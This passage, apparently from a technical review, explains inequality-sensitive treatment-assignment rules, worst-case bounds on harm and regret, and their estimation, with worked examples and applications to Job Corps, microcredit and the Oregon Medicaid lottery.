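Ai and colleagues allow the utility of an outcome to depend on features of the whole distribution, such as its average or a quantile. Their method also chooses the policy's complexity by testing candidate rules on data not used for estimation. They applied it to 11,008 people from the JTPA study. Each rule sets an earnings limit for each level of education, and the limit cannot rise with education, so that less educated people have priority.

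Ai and colleagues maximised average earnings divided by the standard deviation of earnings. Compared with the rule that maximises average earnings, their rule lowers the average by 0.42%, from $16,202 to $16,133, and the standard deviation by 0.88%. This objective is hard to defend. It ranks a society in which everyone has 1 above one in which half have 2 and half have 3, because the first has no spread. In the three-outcome example, it would reject the treatment if everybody's untreated utility were 1, even though no patient could then lose from treatment. Their method would work equally well with a better objective.

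### When even the results are uncertain

So far we have assumed that the trial shows the outcome of everyone in it. When it does not, the way we write the power formula matters. Zambrano (2025), in *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment*, calculates the equally distributed equivalent in each state of the world and then applies one of three standard criteria. A Bayesian evaluator assigns probabilities to the states and maximises the expected equivalent. A maximin evaluator chooses the policy whose lowest equivalent is highest. A minimax-regret evaluator minimises the largest possible shortfall from the better treatment.

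If the data determine how outcomes are distributed under each treatment, the raw power-law value and its equivalent always lead to the same policy. Otherwise they may lead to different ones. Suppose an old treatment succeeds for 60% of patients, and a new one is equally likely to succeed for 20% or for 90%. With a utility of 4 for success and 1 for failure, and λ = −1, the raw value is 0.75 times the success rate, so the old treatment is better (0.45 against an expected 0.41). But the equivalent is 1.82 for the old treatment and either 1.18 or 3.08 for the new one, with an average of 2.13, so a Bayesian who uses equivalents would choose the new treatment.

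λ therefore matters here even with only two outcome levels. At λ = 1 the evaluator would keep the old treatment, because its expected success rate is higher. Zambrano proves that an inequality-averse Bayesian accepts every new treatment that an inequality-neutral one accepts, and sometimes more, if the only outcomes are success and failure and the old success rate is known. It may seem odd that someone who dislikes inequality should be more willing to gamble. The reason is that, at λ = −1, the equivalent rises faster and faster as the success rate approaches 100%, since the few remaining failures hold it down.

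Zambrano justifies the equivalents with Fleurbaey's argument that, when everyone shares the same fate, society should have the same attitude to risk as a single person. Averaging the raw values would add risk aversion that the evaluator does not have.

He applies the Bayesian criterion to trials that expanded access to microcredit, using a model by the economist Rachael Meager. The policy choice is whether to expand credit in a country. The table gives the expected effect on a household's consumption over two weeks, in 2009 dollars adjusted for local prices.

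| Country | Effect on the average (λ = 1) | Effect on the equivalent (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | 13.82 | −3.11 |
| India | 3.00 | −1.20 |
| Mexico | 5.65 | −3.76 |
| Mongolia | 8.58 | −1.35 |
| Morocco | −2.57 | 2.55 |

The recommendation reverses in all five countries. This may come partly from the model's assumption that the logarithm of consumption follows a normal distribution. One number sets the spread at both ends, so if credit makes the rich richer, the model tends to show the poor becoming poorer as well.

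Zambrano's other application is Job Corps, an American education and training programme for disadvantaged young people. A lottery decided who could join, but researchers observe wages only for people with jobs. Training may change who has a job, so the employed people in the two arms may not be comparable. The data therefore give only ranges for the equivalents. He uses minimax regret to calculate what share of people to train, based on three published methods that give progressively narrower ranges.

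| Method | Share trained at λ = 1 | Share trained at λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Manski | 59% | 42% |
| Lee | 66% | 95% |
| Chen and Flores | 100% | 100% |

With the widest ranges, lowering λ from 1 to −1 reduces the largest possible regret of training nobody from $6.60 to $4.50 an hour and increases that of training everybody from $4.60 to $5.20, so the recommended share of people to train falls. Under Lee's method, the first regret rises and the second falls, so the recommended share rises. With Chen and Flores's ranges, training is better in every possible state at both values of λ, so the recommendation is to train everyone.

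## Bounding the value and choosing under ambiguity

A hospital that keeps Ben-Michael's original formula gets only a range for the value of most lotteries. To choose a policy, it needs the two ends of each range and a rule for comparing ranges that overlap.

### The lowest and highest possible value

Suppose everyone in a group with the same recorded characteristics gets the treatment with probability π. The trial shows how utility is distributed in each arm, but not which untreated utility goes with which treated utility.

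In the earlier example, two people have utilities 1 and 2 untreated, and 2 and 4 treated. A coin flip gives them expected utilities of 1.5 and 3 if treatment keeps their order, and 2.5 and 2 if treatment reverses it. Both pairs add up to 4.5, but the second is more equal, so it has the higher value whenever λ is below 1. Repeatedly swapping the treated utilities of two people whose order reverses turns any matching of untreated and treated utilities into one that keeps everybody's rank, and no swap raises the value. The value is therefore lowest when people rank the same with and without the treatment. Swaps in the opposite direction never lower the value, so it is highest when the ranks are reversed.

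Let Q₀(τ) and Q₁(τ) be the untreated and treated utilities at rank τ, which again runs from 0 for the worst off to 1 for the best off. With g(m) = (m^λ − 1)/λ as before, the two ends of the range for λ below 1 are

lowest value = ∫ g( (1 − π) Q₀(τ) + π Q₁(τ) ) dτ

highest value = ∫ g( (1 − π) Q₀(τ) + π Q₁(1 − τ) ) dτ

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. Only the last term differs. In the second formula, the person at the bottom without the treatment gets the utility at the top with it.

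Both formulas are special cases of a theorem by Cambanis, Simons and Stout (1976), in *Inequalities for Ek(X, Y) when the Marginals are Fixed*. They call a function k quasi-antitone if

k(x, y) + k(x′, y′) ≤ k(x, y′) + k(x′, y)

whenever x ≤ x′ and y ≤ y′, and quasi-monotone if the inequality points the other way. For a quasi-antitone function, matching equal ranks gives the lowest possible average and matching opposite ranks gives the highest. A person's contribution to the power-law value is quasi-antitone when λ is below 1 and quasi-monotone when λ is above 1, so the two ends change places at λ = 1. At λ = 2, the coin flip in the trial example is worth 4.01 if the ranks stay the same and 3.11 if they are reversed. The theorem also says that every number between the two ends is possible, so the range has no gaps.

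Tchen (1980), in *Inequalities for Distributions with Given Marginals*, proved that the average of any such function moves in one direction as the two variables become more closely associated. An analyst who can rule out some patterns of association can therefore narrow the bounds. If people who do well untreated are at least as likely as others to do well treated, then for λ < 1 the highest possible value is the one under independence. In the trial example, that assumption means the share harmed, h, is at most 0.2 and the value of the coin flip at λ = −1 is at most 0.525.

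Without further information about h, the coin flip can be worth anything from 0.435, if ranks are unchanged (h = 0), to 0.615, if ranks are reversed (h = 0.4). The earlier blood test confines h to between 0.05 and 0.15, which narrows the range to 0.458–0.503. The analyst finds such a range by applying the formulas within each group and averaging the results over the groups.

The integrals also work for continuous outcomes. Suppose utility is spread evenly from 1 to 3 without the treatment and from 2 to 4 with it. If a coin flip decides who is treated and the treatment reverses people's ranks, everybody has an expected utility of 2.5, which gives a value of 0.6 at λ = −1. If the ranks stay the same, the value is 0.576. Treating everybody has a value of 0.653, which is higher than that of any lottery under any matching, so here the hospital can choose without knowing the joint distribution.

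### Why regret needs a linear program

Regret has no such formula in general. For one person, it is g applied to the better of her two utilities, minus g applied to her expected utility under the policy. When λ is below 1, the first term is highest if the ranks are reversed, since the oracle policy gains most when people who do badly under one option do well under the other. The second term is lowest if the ranks stay the same, so no single matching both maximizes the first term and minimizes the second.

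For example, suppose that in both arms a third of patients have no recovery (utility 1), a third have partial recovery (2) and a third have full recovery (4). The table gives the regret of a coin flip at λ = −1 for three ways of matching the arms.

| Matching of untreated and treated utilities | Regret of a coin flip |
|---|---|
| Same ranks: 1 with 1, 2 with 2, 4 with 4 | 0 |
| Reversed ranks: 1 with 4, 2 with 2, 4 with 1 | 0.100 |
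| Shifted: 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 4 with 1 | 0.133 |

The shifted matching gives the highest regret, although it neither keeps the ranks nor reverses them. Subtracting the lowest possible value of the coin flip from the highest possible value of the oracle policy gives 0.25. This is a valid upper limit on the regret, but it is nearly twice the actual maximum because the two extremes require different matchings.

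Ben-Michael therefore finds the worst case by linear programming. The unknowns are the shares of people with each pair of potential outcomes, nine in this example. They cannot be negative, and they must add up to the distribution observed in each arm, which gives five equations. Regret is a weighted sum of the shares, so a standard algorithm can find the shares that make it largest. The method repeats this for each set of characteristics and averages the results. It needs a finite list of outcome levels, so it cannot handle continuous outcomes directly.

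With only success and failure, regret is simple again. In the trial example it is

(0.1 + h) × (g(4) − g(1 + 3π)) + h × (g(4) − g(4 − 3π))

The first term is the shortfall of the helped people, and the second is the shortfall of the harmed people. Neither bracket is ever negative, so every policy has its highest regret when h is 0.4.

### Maximin value and minimax regret in the trial example

The maximin policy is the one with the highest worst-case value. For λ below 1, the worst case for every lottery is h = 0. Nobody is harmed in that case, so the maximin policy is to treat everybody at every λ.

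The minimax regret rule chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, so here it recommends whatever is best when h is 0.4. The treatment would then help 50 people and harm 40. The earlier formula for the best probability still applies, with 50/40 in place of 20/10:

(1 + 3π) / (4 − 3π) = 1.25^(1/(1−λ))

The solution is to treat 68% of people at λ = 1/2, 59% at λ = 0 and 55% at λ = −1, and to treat everybody when λ is above the earlier threshold of about 0.84.

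The two rules therefore have their worst cases at opposite ends of the range of h. With fixed success rates, a higher h means fewer people who fail whatever the hospital does. At h = 0, 40 people in 100 have utility 1 under any policy, so every policy has a low value. At h = 0.4, everybody would succeed with the right treatment, so the oracle policy gives everybody a utility of 4 and every attainable policy falls well short of it.

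| Policy (λ = −1) | Value if h = 0 | Value if h = 0.4 | Regret if h = 0 | Regret if h = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.075 | 0.375 |
| Treat 55% | 0.437 | 0.616 | 0.013 | 0.134 |
| Treat 67% | 0.442 | 0.608 | 0.008 | 0.142 |
| Treat everybody | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.300 |

Treating 55% of patients by lottery instead of treating everybody lowers the equally distributed equivalent from 1.82 to 1.78 if h is 0 and raises it from 1.82 to 2.60 if h is 0.4. Someone who accepts λ = −1 and has no idea what h is would probably think the possible gain is worth the possible loss. But the lottery also produces 4.5 fewer successes per 100 patients, whatever h is.

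The rules still disagree when the hospital has the blood test. Maximin uses the lowest possible harm in each group and recommends treating everybody with a poor result and nobody with a good one. Minimax regret uses the highest possible harm. At λ = −1, it recommends treating 78% of patients with a poor result and 36% of those with a good one, although the trial shows that the treatment lowers the success rate in the second group.

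### Arguments for each rule

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 because he thought maximin too pessimistic. The economist Charles Manski later made a similar case about treatments. Suppose that an old drug succeeds for 60% of patients and that a new one's success rate could be anything from 30% to 100%. Under maximin, every patient gets the old drug, and this would be true even if the new drug's lowest possible rate were 59%. Minimax regret instead minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the better choice. If a share π of patients get the new drug, the shortfall is 0.3π if its rate is 30% and 0.4(1 − π) if its rate is 100%. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens when about 57% of patients get the new drug. Ben-Michael and colleagues also say that minimax regret is popular because maximin tends to be too conservative.

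This argument is weaker in the trial example. Maximin does not keep patients on the old treatment there, and the trial determines the exact value of the policy it recommends. A hospital that treats everybody knows that it has achieved 0.45 at λ = −1, whereas one that treats 55% knows only that it has achieved at least 0.437.

Maximin also ranks policies more consistently than minimax regret. The economist Jörg Stoye points out that under minimax regret, the ranking of two policies can depend on which other policies are available. Maximin scores each policy by its own worst case, so adding a third policy cannot change how two others compare.

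The choice also depends on what regret is measured against. At h = 0.4, even the best lottery falls short of the oracle policy by 0.134, a gap so large that the possibility of h = 0 has no effect on the choice. The rule is then as one-sided as maximin. Regret can instead be measured against the best policy for a hospital that knows h but not who is harmed. That policy treats everybody if h = 0 and 55% if h = 0.4. Treating 67% then minimizes the worst-case regret, which is about 0.008 in both cases. Ben-Michael's method covers regret against the oracle but not against the best policy in a restricted class, which he leaves to future work.

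A hospital willing to assign probabilities to the values of h needs neither rule. Any policy's value is linear in h, so only the mean of h under those probabilities matters. If the hospital considers all values from 0 to 0.4 equally likely, the mean is 0.2 and the best probability of treatment at λ = −1 is 58%. Maximin amounts to being certain that h is 0, and minimax regret against the oracle amounts to being certain that it is 0.4.

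### The Nash bargaining variant

On a poster about the same method, Ben-Michael adds another objective to the power family, which he calls the Nash cooperative bargaining value:

V^N(π) = E[ 1{helped} log π(X) + 1{harmed} log(1 − π(X)) ]

1{helped} is 1 for people the treatment helps and 0 for everyone else, and 1{harmed} is defined the same way for people it harms. The formula follows from the λ = 0 rule if we measure each person's utility from the worse of her two potential outcomes. A helped person's expected gain over her worse outcome is π times the full benefit, so its logarithm is log π plus a constant that does not depend on the policy. A harmed person's expected gain is (1 − π) times what she would lose from treatment. People the treatment does not affect have no gain under any policy, and the formula leaves them out.

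The best treatment probability for a group is the share of helped people among those the treatment affects. In the trial example this is

π = (0.1 + h) / (0.1 + 2h)

which falls from 1 at h = 0 to 0.67 at h = 0.1 and 0.56 at h = 0.4.

Maximin and minimax regret both recommend treating 56% here. The oracle policy gives every affected person the better outcome, so each contributes log 1 = 0 and regret is minus the value. Both logarithms are negative for any lottery, so the worst case under either rule is the one with the most affected people, h = 0.4.

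The variant has the invariance that Kaneko and Nakamura wanted, since changing the unit or the zero of anyone's utility scale leaves the choice the same. It also does not require utilities to be positive. But it ignores how much people gain or lose. If a drug saves the life of one of every three people it affects and gives the other two a brief headache, the variant gives each patient a one-in-three chance of getting the drug. With a reasonable utility for a headache, maximizing the power-law value would mean treating everybody or nearly everybody.

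### Counting harm more heavily than benefit

The share harmed also matters under the asymmetric utilities of Ben-Michael and colleagues. If treating a helped person counts as a gain of u_g, treating a harmed person counts as a loss of u_l, and the treatment costs nothing, the advantage of treating everybody over treating nobody in the trial example is

0.1 u_g − (u_l − u_g) h

Because this objective is linear in the treatment probability, a lottery is never better than both alternatives when h is known.

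The solution depends on the comparison policy. For each comparison, it is the deterministic policy with the smallest worst-case loss relative to that comparison. The results for the trial example are below, where k = u_l/u_g is the weight on harm.

| Comparison policy | When the rule treats everybody |
|---|---|
| Treat nobody | k is at most 1.25 |
| Oracle (minimax regret) | k is at most 1.5 |
| Treat everybody | at every k of 1 or more |

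If harm counts twice as much as benefit and u_g is 3, the advantage of treating everybody lies between −0.9 and 0.3. Someone who starts from treating nobody could lose 0.9 by treating, so they do not treat, while someone who starts from treating everybody could lose 0.3 by stopping, so they continue. Compared with the oracle, treating everybody could lose up to 0.9 and treating nobody up to 0.3, so treating nobody is the better choice by this criterion.

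The appropriate comparison depends partly on who should bear the burden of proof. Using current practice as the standard protects that practice, whatever it is. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to right heart catheterisation, an invasive diagnostic procedure for critically ill patients, and found that the recommended rules changed substantially with both the comparison and the weights.

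They acknowledge that lotteries could do better. In the example with k = 2, treating a share π = 0.25 of patients cuts the worst-case regret from 0.3 to 0.225, since the possible shortfalls, 0.9π and 0.3(1 − π), are then equal. This lottery is a response to ignorance about h, not a way of being fair to helped and harmed people. The blood test would remove the need for it, because the advantage of treatment is between 0.6 and 0.9 among patients with a poor result and always negative among those with a good result. All three comparisons then lead to treating only patients with a poor result.

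*Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (Zhang, Luo and He, 2026) extends the idea to outcomes that have an order but no natural numerical values, such as "worse", "unchanged" and "improved". It divides people only into those who strictly benefit from the treatment and everyone else, so it doesn't need a utility for every pair of outcomes. Suppose treatment has a value of 3 for a person who benefits and −1, perhaps because of side effects, for a person who does not. Treatment is then worthwhile if the chance of benefit is above 1/4. In the trial example, that chance is known only to be between 0.1 and 0.5. The minimax regret rule recommends treatment because the midpoint of this range, 0.3, is above the threshold.

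Cui and Han (2024), in *Policy Learning with Distributional Welfare*, instead evaluate treatments by a chosen quantile of individual gains. A prudent policymaker might treat a group only if the person at the lower quartile of gains would not lose. In the trial example, this person loses if h is above 0.25, which the trial cannot rule out, and never gains, because at most half of the people do. Minimax regret therefore recommends against treatment. With the median in place of the lower quartile, the rule resembles a majority vote in which everyone knows how the treatment would affect them.

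### Capping the worst-case harm

A hospital can set a limit on harm instead of giving it a weight. Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, start from the policy already in use and look for the change that raises the average outcome most while keeping expected harm below a cap, even under the worst joint distribution that the data allow. A person is harmed if she does worse under the new policy than she would have under the old one.

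With two treatments, the solution is to rank groups by a priority score and move them to their better treatment in that order until the cap is reached:

score = average gain from switching / worst-case harm from switching

When the outcome is either success or failure, the worst-case harm is the upper limit on the share harmed given earlier. If nobody in the trial example gets the treatment now, the gain is 0.1, the worst-case harm is 0.4 and the score is 0.25. Under a cap of 10 harmed people per 100, the hospital can treat a quarter of its patients, which raises the success rate only from 50% to 52.5%. If the hospital assumes that the two potential outcomes are not negatively associated, the worst-case harm falls to 0.2, and it can treat half. With the blood test, it can treat everybody with a poor result, which harms at most 5 people per 100 and raises the success rate to 65%.

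Ranking groups by the score can differ from ranking them by average gain. In one of the paper's examples, switching each group to its best treatment raises the success rate from 15% to 65% in the first group and from 55% to 95% in the second. The first group gains more on average. But the best treatment fails for only 5% of the second group, so switching can harm at most 5% of that group, compared with 15% of the first. The second group scores 8 and the first scores 3.3, so the second group switches first.

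For outcomes with more levels, Scauda and colleagues measure harm by the average size of the losses. This average is largest under the matching that reverses ranks, by the same theorem that gives the ends of the power-law range. The matching with the highest power-law value for a lottery is therefore also the one in which treating everybody does the most harm. For the utilities spread evenly from 1 to 3 untreated and from 2 to 4 treated, the average loss is at most 0.125 per person, against an average gain of 1.

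When there are more than two treatments, patients can often go straight to the best one. This holds if the best treatment gives higher utility at every rank. Otherwise a middle option can be safer. Suppose the current treatment gives utility 2 to 30% of patients and 0 to the rest, a second gives 1 to everybody, and a third gives 2 to 60% and 0 to the rest. Moving everybody to the second treatment raises the average from 0.6 to 1 and causes an average loss of 0.3. Moving two thirds of patients to the third treatment also raises the average to 1, but could cause an average loss of 0.4.

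Scauda and colleagues illustrate the scores with data on 987 patients from I-SPY2, a trial of several breast cancer drugs. In two of the three rankings, control-group patients with triple-negative tumours had the strongest case for a change of treatment. Tumours disappeared in 19% of these patients, compared with 66% of patients with triple-negative tumours who received pembrolizumab. The third ranking, which allows any joint distribution, put three groups in the top tier. Simulations with so few patients per group recovered only about half of the true top three or top six, and the analysis is not meant as clinical advice.

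A cap depends even more on the starting point than a weight on harm does. In the trial example, with the same cap of 10 per 100, a hospital that already treats everybody would have no reason to change, while one that treats nobody could switch only a quarter of its patients to treatment. The cap also applies to the whole population, so all the harm could fall on one group.

The cap protects people who would lose from the change, however well off they are, whereas a low λ in the power-law value protects people who end up badly off, whether or not the policy is the cause. In the trial example, a patient who would fail either way has the lowest utility under every policy but does not count towards the cap. Arrow objected that under maximin a tiny benefit to the worst off could outweigh any loss to others. This objection does not apply to the cap, because the hospital still maximises the average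 outcome within it.

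## Estimating the bounds: the Oregon Medicaid lottery

In the trial example we knew the success rate in each arm exactly. With real data, an analyst must estimate how outcomes are distributed for people with each combination of characteristics, and errors in those estimates carry over into the bounds and the recommended policy. Ben-Michael developed a procedure for this and applied it to the 2008 Oregon lottery. His data cover 13,009 people, and the lottery selected 48% of them for an offer of Medicaid. A person's utility is 10 minus the number of emergency department visits she made for problems a primary care doctor could have treated. Visits are capped at 10, so there are 11 possible outcomes.

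### One linear program per person

The procedure first uses each person's characteristics X to predict the probability that she makes each number of visits from 0 to 10, both if the lottery does not select her and if it does. Ben-Michael's poster describes these characteristics as socioeconomic and health-related. They include earlier emergency visits and a diagnosis of depression.

Next comes the worst case. Let p(a, b) be the share of people with these characteristics who would make a visits if not selected and b visits if selected. There are 11 × 11 = 121 of these unknown shares. For a policy that selects such people with probability π, the program is to choose the shares that maximise

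Σ p(a, b) × [ g(10 − min(a, b)) − g(10 − (1 − π)a − πb) ]

where the sum runs over all 121 pairs and g(m) = (m^λ − 1)/λ as before. The bracket is the regret for one type of person. The oracle policy gives her the option with fewer visits, while the actual policy leaves her with the average of a and b. At λ = 1 and π = 0.48, someone who would make two visits if not selected and none if selected has a regret of 0.52 × 2 = 1.04.

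As in the example with three outcome levels, the shares cannot be negative and must add up to the predicted distribution in each arm. This gives 22 equations, but one is redundant because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, which leaves 21. The simplex algorithm, the standard method for such problems, therefore returns a solution in which at most 21 of the 121 shares are above zero.

The analyst solves the program for each of the 13,009 people and averages the results. Ben-Michael calls these conditional linear programs because the right-hand side of the equations depends on the person's characteristics. The bracket depends on π, so each new candidate policy requires solving a new set of programs.

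Khandamiryan and Semenova (2026), in *Adaptive Estimation of Aggregated Values of Conditional Linear Programs*, use the same structure to bound how people respond to welfare reforms and to predict consumer demand. They also prove that what we saw with the blood test holds for such linear programs in general, so using people's characteristics never widens the range.

### Correcting the predictions

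Prediction software often pulls unusual predictions towards the average to avoid fitting noise. This makes the predictions more reliable overall but biases the bounds.

The highest possible share harmed illustrates how the correction works because its program has a known solution. The solution is the smaller of the success rate without treatment (50% in the trial example) and the failure rate with it (40%). If the software predicts a 35% failure rate among treated people, the estimated limit is 35%, below the true 40%.

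We can correct this using the participants' actual results. In a trial that treats half of its participants, each treated person represents two people, so we subtract the predicted 0.35 from each treated participant's result (1 for failure, 0 for success) and double the difference. Untreated participants contribute zero. The average over all participants is 0.5 × 2 × (0.40 − 0.35) = 0.05, and adding it to the estimate gives 0.40.

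We corrected the treated failure rate and not the untreated success rate because only the first determines the limit. In a larger program it is harder to see which predictions matter and by how much, but the algorithm supplies this information. Along with the shares, called the primal solution, it returns one number for each equation, which measures how fast the bound changes when the right-hand side of that equation changes. These numbers are the dual solution. Here they are 1 for the treated failure rate and 0 for the untreated success rate. The corrected estimate is the average over participants of

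Σ regret × estimated share + Σ dual number × weighted prediction error

The first sum runs over the 121 types and the second over the 21 equations. For treatment policies, the bracket follows from the chosen utilities, λ and π, so only the dual correction is needed. In other applications, the quantities in the bracket must also be estimated, and Ben-Michael then also adds their prediction errors, multiplied by the primal solution.

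If the same people were used to fit the model and to correct its predictions, the model's errors would look too small. Khandamiryan and Semenova therefore split the sample into parts and make predictions for each part with a model fitted to the others, a method called cross-fitting. To construct confidence intervals, they repeatedly give participants random weights and record how much the estimated bound changes.

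### Near ties and the margin condition

The correction fails if the predictions are so poor that the algorithm picks the wrong solution. In the trial example, a predicted failure rate of 52% among treated people would make the untreated success rate of 50% look smaller. The dual numbers would then be 0 and 1 instead of 1 and 0, and the corrected estimate would be 0.5 instead of 0.4, however many participants there were.

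Such a mistake is possible only if the prediction error exceeds the gap between the two candidates, which is 0.1 here. A small gap makes the mistake more likely but also cheaper. What matters is therefore how many people have small gaps, and Ben-Michael makes this an explicit assumption called the margin condition:

P(best solution − second-best solution ≤ t) ≤ t^α

up to a constant factor, for small t. At α = 1, halving t halves the limit on the share of people whose gap is below t. At α = 0 the condition says nothing, and larger values of α mean that near ties are rarer.

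The accuracy of the bound follows almost immediately. Let ε be the largest error in the predicted probabilities. The algorithm can pick the wrong solution only for people whose gap is at most about ε, and their share is at most about ε^α. For each of them the mistake costs at most about ε. The bias left after the correction is therefore of order

ε^α × ε = ε^(1+α)

plus terms that shrink faster than the ordinary sampling error. If α = 1 and the predictions are off by five percentage points, this is 0.0025. The sampling error for 13,009 people is of order 1/√13,009, or about 0.009, so fairly crude predictions can be good enough.

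Whether the margin condition holds depends on the characteristics. Khandamiryan and Semenova show that exact ties almost never occur if at least one continuous characteristic affects the outcome probabilities. If all the characteristics take only a few values, such as yes or no for a diagnosis, large groups of people share the same probabilities and could all be tied at once. They also find that when two different sets of shares give the same highest regret, it does not matter which one the algorithm returns. Ties cause problems only when there are two different dual solutions, because the bound then responds at different rates to a rise and a fall in some probability.

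An alternative method, which Khandamiryan and Semenova credit to Wenlong Ji, Lihua Lei and Asher Spector, gives valid bounds even if the prediction model is wrong, but those bounds can be wider than the data require. It works because choosing the wrong limit only makes the bounds wider. In the trial example, both 0.5 and 0.4 are valid upper limits on the share harmed, so choosing 0.5 gives a limit that is correct but higher than necessary.

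### Smoothing the program

Ben-Michael's second estimator avoids sudden switches between solutions. It adds a term that rewards spread-out shares, so that the program maximises

average regret + (1/η) × entropy of the shares

Entropy is highest when the shares are spread as evenly as the equations allow. To get the solution, we start with e^(η × regret) for each pair (a, b) and multiply each row and each column by its own factor, chosen so that the totals match the two sets of predicted probabilities. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds these factors by alternately rescaling the rows and columns until the totals stop changing.

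In the trial example at λ = −1, a coin flip has a regret of 0.15 for each person whom treatment would help or harm and zero for everyone else. The smoothed program gives the following results.

| η | Share harmed in the solution | Regret of a coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0.218 | 0.080 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.120 |
| 20 | 0.395 | 0.134 |
| No smoothing | 0.400 | 0.135 |

The strongest smoothing (η = 0) makes the potential outcomes independent. As η grows, the solution approaches the true worst case, and the error shrinks exponentially. Until it gets there, the smoothed figure understates the worst case, so reporting it as an upper bound on regret is too optimistic.

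The right value of the smoothing parameter η depends on λ. For someone who would make two emergency visits if not selected and none if selected, a coin flip gives a regret of 1 at λ = 1, but only 1/9 − 1/10, or about 0.011, at λ = −1. The same η therefore smooths about 90 times as strongly at λ = −1. With η = 10, the result would be close to the true worst case at λ = 1 but close to assuming independence at λ = −1. Comparing regrets across values of λ with a fixed η would mix up the effect of λ with the effect of the smoothing.

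### From bounds to a policy

The last step is to search for the policy with the lowest worst-case regret, averaged over the participants. The search covers a chosen class of policies, for instance those in which the probability of selection depends on a weighted score of a few characteristics. Ben-Michael measures the quality of the result by its excess regret, the learned policy's worst-case regret minus the lowest worst-case regret that any policy in the class achieves. For the unsmoothed estimator, this is at most of order

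complexity of the class + ε^(1+α)

For a class with a fixed number of adjustable weights, the first term shrinks like 1/√n as the number of participants n grows. More weights let the policy fit people better but also make it easier to fit noise. With smoothing, the smoothing error replaces the second term.

Excess regret goes to zero as the trial grows, but regret against the oracle does not, because we cannot tell from the trial which people the offer helps.

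### Results for the lottery

Compared with the oracle policy, the actual lottery may have caused up to 0.37 extra visits per person, and at most 21.9% of people made more visits than they would have under the oracle. At λ = 1, Ben-Michael's method learns a rule that selects nobody. At lower values of λ, the rule selects some people and is more likely to select those with more past emergency visits. The lower λ is, the less the probability of selection rises with past visits.

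The figure of 0.37 is close to its maximum, because people in the study made about 0.4 visits each on average and the oracle cannot avoid more visits than there were. In this worst case, the right choice for each person would have prevented roughly nine tenths of all visits.

This happens because visits are rare. Suppose that 20% of people make two visits each in either arm and the rest make none. If the offer affects nobody, the same 20% would visit either way and the lottery has no regret. If the people who would visit with the offer are all different from those who would visit without it, an oracle would prevent every visit, and the lottery's regret is 0.4. The data fit both cases equally well. Knowing people's characteristics lowers the upper figure only for groups in which the shares who would make any visits in the two arms add up to more than 100%, and few people visit emergency departments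 that often. The 21.9% has a similar ceiling, which is the share of people who made at least one visit.

In practice, Oregon could therefore have prevented far fewer than 0.37 visits per person. In a poster on an early version of the analysis, Ben-Michael reports that the offer raised emergency visits by 12%. If that also holds for visits treatable in primary care, the average would be about 0.38 without the offer and 0.42 with it. Selecting nobody would then have prevented about 0.02 visits per person (0.48 × 0.045). To avoid the rest of the 0.37, the state would have needed to know each person's type.

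At λ = 1, as in the trial example, ranking policies by regret is the same as ranking them by their averages. The best rule is therefore the one with the fewest expected visits, and the elaborate procedure is not needed to find it. "Select nobody" means that no group large enough for the policy class to pick out appeared to make fewer visits with the offer.

### Why lower values of λ bring back the lottery

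At lower values of λ, it seems strange to select frequent visitors if the offer makes people visit more. A simplified version of the problem shows how this can happen. Suppose each person makes either no visits or v visits, and the offer raises the chance of visiting by 12%. In the worst case for regret, nobody would visit both with and without the offer. For every 100 people who would visit only without it (the offer helps them), there are then 112 who would visit only with it (the offer harms them). By the same reasoning as in the trial example, the best probability of selection satisfies

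(10 − v + πv) / (10 − πv) = (100/112)^(1/(1−λ))

or is 0 if no π between 0 and 1 does.

| λ | v = 1 | v = 3 | v = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1/2 | 0% | 18% | 33% |
| 0 | 0% | 34% | 42% |
| −1 | 23% | 42% | 46% |

People with more visits at stake get a higher chance of selection, and the gap between v = 3 and v = 5 narrows from 15 percentage points at λ = 1/2 to 4 at λ = −1. This matches the Oregon results if past visits predict how many visits are at stake. As λ falls further, every probability in the table approaches 1/2.

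This calculation provides no evidence that Medicaid helps frequent visitors avoid the emergency department. They get a lottery because they have a lot to lose either way and because minimax regret assumes that the people who lose from the offer and the people who gain from it are as numerous as the data allow. The same data are also consistent with an offer that prevents no visits and adds a few. If so, the best policy would be to select nobody at every λ. For Oregon, this is probably closer to the truth than an offer that prevents every visit that would otherwise take place. Someone who agrees could limit the optimization to joint distributions in which people who visit often without the offer also tend to visit often with it.

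### Regret in comparable units

A change of units can explain why Ben-Michael's estimated regret falls between λ = 1 and λ = −1. The table shows how much the units matter in a group where 20% of people would make two visits only if selected, and another 20% only if not. It gives the regret of a lottery that selects 48%, first in the units of the power-law value and then as a difference between equally distributed equivalents.

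| λ | Regret in power-law units | Regret as a difference in equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0 | 0.042 | 0.413 |
| −1 | 0.0044 | 0.426 |

The raw figure falls by a factor of 90, while the equivalent rises slightly. The rise makes sense for a person who dislikes inequality, because expected utility varies between people under the lottery, while everybody has 10 under the oracle. The calculation would have to be redone with the real data to see whether the same reversal occurs.

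On the poster, Ben-Michael instead plots the regret as a unitless percentage of a maximum. Equivalents, however, can be read as visits because utility is 10 minus visits. A difference of 0.426 means that the lottery is as bad as giving everybody 0.426 more visits than under the oracle.

### People with ten visits

For people with ten or more visits, whose utility is 0, the formula breaks down when λ is 0 or negative. Ben-Michael reports learned rules for λ = 0 and for negative values, but does not explain in the paper or its appendices how he handled this problem.

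How the analysis handles these people could affect the learned rules a lot. If someone would make ten visits with or without the offer, her regret is infinity minus infinity, which a programmer can reasonably set to zero because no policy makes a difference to her. The more serious case is a person who would make ten visits without the offer and none with it. Her expected utility is 10π, so a policy that never selects people like her has infinite regret. The worst-case program will include such people whenever the predicted probability of ten visits is above zero, however small. The recommended policy would then have to give everyone in the group some chance of selection.

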